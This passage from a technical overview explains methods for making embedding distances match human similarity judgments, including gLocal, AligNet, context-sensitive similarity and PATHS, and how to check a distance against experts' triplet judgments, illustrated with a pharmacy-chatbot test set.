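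The gLocal transform did not consistently help models trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these embeddings lack some of the concepts people use, which a linear map can't add. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) applied the simpler refit to six pretrained image models. Odd-one-out accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, to between 48% and 55%, still well below the noise ceiling of about 67%. They also found that the models' middle layers matched people's judgments better than the last layers did, so taking the embedding from another layer may be an easy first step.

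### Retraining the model with AligNet

A linear map can only reweight and mix what the embedding already contains, whereas retraining can change the model itself. That takes many more judgments than people can supply, so Muttenthaler and colleagues generated them in a later method called AligNet:

1. They refitted the embedding of a large image model, SigLIP, to the THINGS answers. They fitted it to estimated probabilities for each choice, so that it would also learn which choices people find uncertain. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of human answers.
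2. They used the teacher to embed the ImageNet pictures, and grouped these into clusters. Each new triplet took two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher estimated the probability of each possible answer.
3. They retrained other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. A penalty on changes to a student's parameters helped to preserve what it already knew.

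If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to the three possible pairs in a triplet, and the student assigns 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the student's loss is 0.34. The loss is 0 only when all three probabilities match, so the student also learns how close the decision was.

Retraining helped most with broad categories, where the students' accuracy rose from as low as 36.1% to between 65.7% and 68.6%. Lizard embeddings moved away from plants and towards other animals. The students' uncertainty also became a better indicator of hard choices, and on broad triplets its correlation with human response times rose from almost nothing to about 0.5.

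Some results did not improve. DINOv1 stayed at 62.9% on fine distinctions, and the classifier ViT-L was already at about 93% on class boundaries, so it had little room to improve. When the models classified pictures after seeing one example per class, accuracy did not improve in 8 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The method also passes on the teacher's mistakes, since every generated answer comes from that teacher, a model fitted to photographs of 1,854 objects.

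Similar retraining has worked for video. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) tuned models on human judgments of how similar social scenes were. After tuning, one model explained 16.0% of the variation in human judgments, up from 4.3%. By comparison, the judgments of half the participants explained 21.3% of the variation in the other half's. The models recognised actions as well as before.

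### Similarity that depends on context

A refitted embedding still gives two pictures the same distance in every situation. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the distance depend on a third picture, the context c:

s(i, j | c) = **x̃**ᵢᵀ A_c **x̃**ⱼ

Here **x̃**ᵢ and **x̃**ⱼ are refitted embeddings of length 1, and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the embedding of the context picture. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise, it gives some directions more weight than others, much as Nosofsky's attention weights do.

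One of their triplets shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model.

Suppose the first entry of each embedding represents animals and the second vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cart's cosine similarity is 0.6 with the dog and 0.8 with the canoe. If the deer changes the weight on the animal entry from 1 to 1.5 and the weight on the vehicle entry from 1 to 0.5, these similarities become 0.9 and 0.4, and the canoe replaces the dog as the odd one out.

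Born and colleagues compared three versions of each model on 125,710 held-out trials, where guessing would score 0.333. The fixed refit is a linear map that ignores the context picture.

| Model | Unchanged embedding | Fixed refit | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
| ViT | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT after AligNet | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

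Adding context improved on the fixed refit by about seven to nine percentage points, even after AligNet retraining. More human data can't close this gap, because a fixed distance has to give the same answer in every context. Suppose 80% of people choose the canoe over the dog when they see a deer, and 80% choose the dog when they see a lorry. If the two contexts are equally common, a fixed distance can match at most half of the choices, while a context-sensitive distance could match 80%.

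The experiment may exaggerate the benefit for ordinary odd-one-out choices. Participants instead picked, from eight options, the two pictures most like a central one. Born and colleagues turned each response into triplets by assuming that the two chosen pictures were also more like each other than like any rejected one. They used the central picture as the context, so a model given this picture had information about what people were comparing that the fixed versions lacked.

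A novelty score also depends on context, such as the purpose of the collection. Someone adding to an archive of farm animals and someone adding to an archive of transport could reasonably disagree about whether a horse and cart is new.

### A separate space for each factor of variation

When users know which factor of variation matters, they can measure distance in a space made for it. *CLAY* (2026) describes an early method, Conditional Similarity Networks, which learns a mask for each condition to select the relevant entries of the embedding. Newer methods let users name the factor in words. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) turns the name of an attribute into a transformation of the whole space. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) gives a vision-language model the image and a prompt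 about the attribute, then uses the model's last internal vector as the embedding.

In a perfect colour space, roses in eight colours would have a Vendi Score of 8, and eight kinds of red flower would have a score of 1. A perfect space for kinds of flower would reverse the scores. Users still have to check that the text changes the distance as intended, since PaLI's embedding hardly responded to questions about colour. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) checks this visually by plotting the same 60 animal pictures under three attributes and showing that they form different groups.

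Sometimes the factor is too broad for one word. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, wanted image search to show a wider range of people. A general embedding also responds to backgrounds and drawing styles, while a short list of attributes, such as skin tone and gender, leaves out disability, age and cultural dress. They built a space called PATHS in three stages:

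1. They embedded phrases that combine a description with a noun, such as "Buddhist" with "doctor", and found the 12 directions along which these phrases varied most. Projecting a picture's 1,408-number embedding onto these directions removes much of the information that isn't about people.
2. They added places to the phrases, such as "at the beach", and removed the directions associated with background.
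3. They showed annotators 30,000 triplets of pictures, asked which person was most different, and fitted a 12 × 12 matrix to the answers.

The search system then picked nine pictures from 100, balancing relevance to the query against distance from the pictures already chosen. The table shows the percentage of result sets that annotators called more diverse than the standard results, minus the percentage they called less diverse.

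| Space used to measure distance | Searches for occupations | Searches with many kinds of people |
|---|---|---|
| General image embedding | −30.6 | +55.6 |
| Skin tone and perceived gender | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |

The general embedding made the occupation results less diverse because many of the pictures differed in style or setting rather than in the people they showed. It did as well as PATHS in the second column, where people filled most of each picture and visual variety usually meant a variety of people.

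Srinivasan and colleagues also tried skipping the first two stages and fitting a map directly to the human triplet judgments. This map predicted held-out judgments about as well as PATHS did but added little diversity to the results. They suggest that there were too few triplets to fit the map's roughly 17,000 numbers, whereas the PATHS matrix has 144. Judging three pictures may also differ from judging the diversity of nine.

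### Whose judgments, and for which items

PATHS reproduces its annotators' priorities. In 100 triplets, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in perceived gender expression. In 81 of these, the annotators usually picked the person who differed in perceived gender expression as the most different. All the ratings, including the final comparisons, came from only eight annotators, in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines. The results therefore show that PATHS suits the group whose judgments shaped it, but other people might weigh these traits differently.

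Researchers disagree about whose judgments to collect. Li and colleagues argue that existing evaluations give too much weight to dominant or expert interpretations, so they collect judgments from the public. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses small panels of specialists, because a mixed group might blur the distinctions that matter in a field. The choice should depend on who will use the score. Averaging people's judgments can also produce a result that represents none of them. If half the judges group flowers by colour and half by kind, a map fitted to all their answers will reflect both criteria and match neither group's judgments well.

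A refit can carry over to new items if they resemble the ones people judged. The gLocal transform raised the CLIP model's correlation with three other sets of human judgments, from 0.29 to 0.61 in one case, but those sets also contained photographs of natural objects. These results are not evidence that the transform would help with medical scans, for instance.

### Whether agreement with people helps a model learn

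In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give a reason to expect agreement to help with learning from few examples. They imagine a teacher describing an unfamiliar object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a chair?" If the learner's own space gives the opposite answer to a fraction ε of these questions, each answer carries less usable information. The number of answers needed is proportional to

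1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

| Answers that differ between teacher and learner | Relative number of answers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A learner whose answers are wrong 90% of the time can reverse every answer and be right nine times in ten. The theory therefore predicts that learners with either high or low agreement will do better than those with moderate agreement.

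Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models against more than 425,000 human judgments and found that the models that agreed most or least with people tended to be more accurate than those with average agreement. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the five models that agreed most with people averaged 48.1% accuracy, the five that agreed least averaged 38.1%, and the five closest to average agreement averaged 26.9%. Agreement explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per class. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which looked least like the photographs people had judged.

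The theory may not explain why the models with the lowest agreement did well. It predicts improvement only when a model contradicts people on more than half of the questions, but image models usually agree with people more often than chance. The BEiT models agreed with people very little but learned well, so differences between model families may explain part of the pattern. The study also compared separate models, so it doesn't show that refitting one model would make it worse before making it better.

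Human agreement and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve classification made models agree less with people about image distortions. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), tuning a model on recordings of brain activity raised its match to the brain from 0.529 to 0.535, while its task accuracy fell from 0.783 to 0.769. Sucholutsky and Griffiths say that matching human judgments may not help in fields such as protein folding, where people's intuitions are poor.

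### Tests on novelty and coverage

The anomaly-detection results for the gLocal transform are direct evidence about a novelty score. The reference set contained pictures of one class, and each test picture's score depended on its distance from its five nearest neighbours in that set. Each percentage is how often a picture from another class scored higher than one from the reference class, so guessing would give 50%.

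The transform helped most when the familiar category included kinds of things missing from the reference set. For example, the reference set might contain bears, leopards and lions, while tigers and wolves also count as familiar because they are large carnivores. On one such test, a CLIP model improved from 73.7% to 87.1%. The refit reduced false novelty for someone interested in broad categories, but someone looking for new species would want the tiger to get a high novelty score. The transform also made another CLIP model slightly worse on three of the five standard datasets.

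Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, tested coverage. Their search algorithm divides a space of possible solutions into cells and tries to find a good solution for each. It learns the space from judgments about which of two solutions is more like a third, and adjusts the embeddings **z** to reduce

max(0, m + D(**z**₁, **z**₂) − D(**z**₁, **z**₃))

where D is distance and the judge found the first solution more like the second than the third. The loss is 0 once the third is farther away than the second by at least the margin m.

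In one task, a robot arm had to reach as many positions as possible. A search using the learned distance found solutions in 77.3% of the cells, compared with 63.2% for the best method without similarity judgments and 79.5% for a search given the arm's true positions. However, the judgments came from a program with access to those positions. People would be less consistent, and they might not agree on what makes two arm movements similar.

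Ding and colleagues also generated sets of pictures. People judged their method's set more diverse in 66.7% of answers, and a standard method's set more diverse in 24.8%. The standard method chose pictures only for how well they matched the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the learned distance and how much from simply seeking diversity. The similarity judgments for this task came from DreamSim, an image distance tuned on human judgments. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, also report that a space learned from human feedback made the final solutions more diverse by human standards.

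### Checking a distance before use

Rystrøm and colleagues provide a method for checking an embedding on the items it will be used for. They asked experts to arrange 20 statements about public policy at a time on a canvas, with similar ones close together. For any statement, the layout shows which of two others is closer, so each layout yields many triplets. The researchers measured agreement as 2 × (share of triplets with the same answer) − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

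They also filtered out near-ties. If two statements lie 5.0 and 5.5 centimetres from a third, the ratio of the distances is only 1.1, and the order may mean little. Agreement between experts rose as the researchers required larger ratios, reaching 0.8 at a ratio of about 3.1.

On Danish policy statements, the embedding models agreed with the experts 18 to 27 points less than the experts agreed with one another. A model's rank on public benchmarks didn't predict how closely it matched the experts, and rewording the models' instructions raised agreement by at most 0.08. The models' ranking on agreement with the experts predicted the quality of the clusters they later produced, with a correlation of 0.86.

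A similar check takes six steps:

1. State the respect in which items should count as different.
2. Draw triplets from the real data, including some where wording and meaning point in opposite directions.
3. Have at least two intended users judge them separately, and discard near-ties.
4. Compare the distance's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with each other.
5. Repeat the comparison for each kind of triplet.
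6. Test the final score on a few whole sets whose novelty or coverage is already known.

Take the pharmacy chatbot again, whose developers want test questions to count as different only if they test different behaviours. Two pharmacists judge 40 triplets, including these:

| First question | Tests the same behaviour | Tests another behaviour | Cosines with the first | Closer in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
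| How much paracetamol can I give my son? | What dose of ibuprofen suits a toddler? | Can you change the date on my prescription? | 0.71 and 0.35 | Same behaviour |
| How much paracetamol can I give my son? | He's three and burning up, how much syrup is safe? | How much paracetamol can I take with warfarin? | 0.58 and 0.74 | Another behaviour |

The pharmacists give the same answer to 36 of the 40 triplets, so their agreement is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. The embedding matches their shared answer on 23 of those 36. It matches exactly one pharmacist on each of the four triplets where they disagree, so it matches 23 × 2 + 4 = 50 of the 80 individual answers, a proportion of 0.625. Its agreement with the pharmacists is therefore 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25.

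Among the 36 triplets with shared answers, the embedding is right on 19 of the 20 where wording and behaviour agree, but on only 4 of the 16 where they conflict. If the triplets were independent, guessing would score that low only about 4% of the time, so the embedding probably reflects wording. The developers could still use it to find near-copies, but shouldn't use it to measure how many behaviours their questions cover.

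If they refit the distance, they should hold out some questions and test it on triplets made from those. If they split only the triplets, the same questions could appear in both the fitting and test data. They should then check that the new diversity score ranks a set of four questions about four behaviours above a set of four reworded questions about two behaviours. This check is needed because in PATHS, a map that predicted triplets well did little to improve the diversity of whole sets.

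The developers should also repeat the check as their questions change. In Ding and colleagues' robot-arm task, the search reached 62.7% coverage with a distance fitted only to judgments of early, random solutions, and 77.3% when the researchers kept collecting judgments and refitting the distance during the search.
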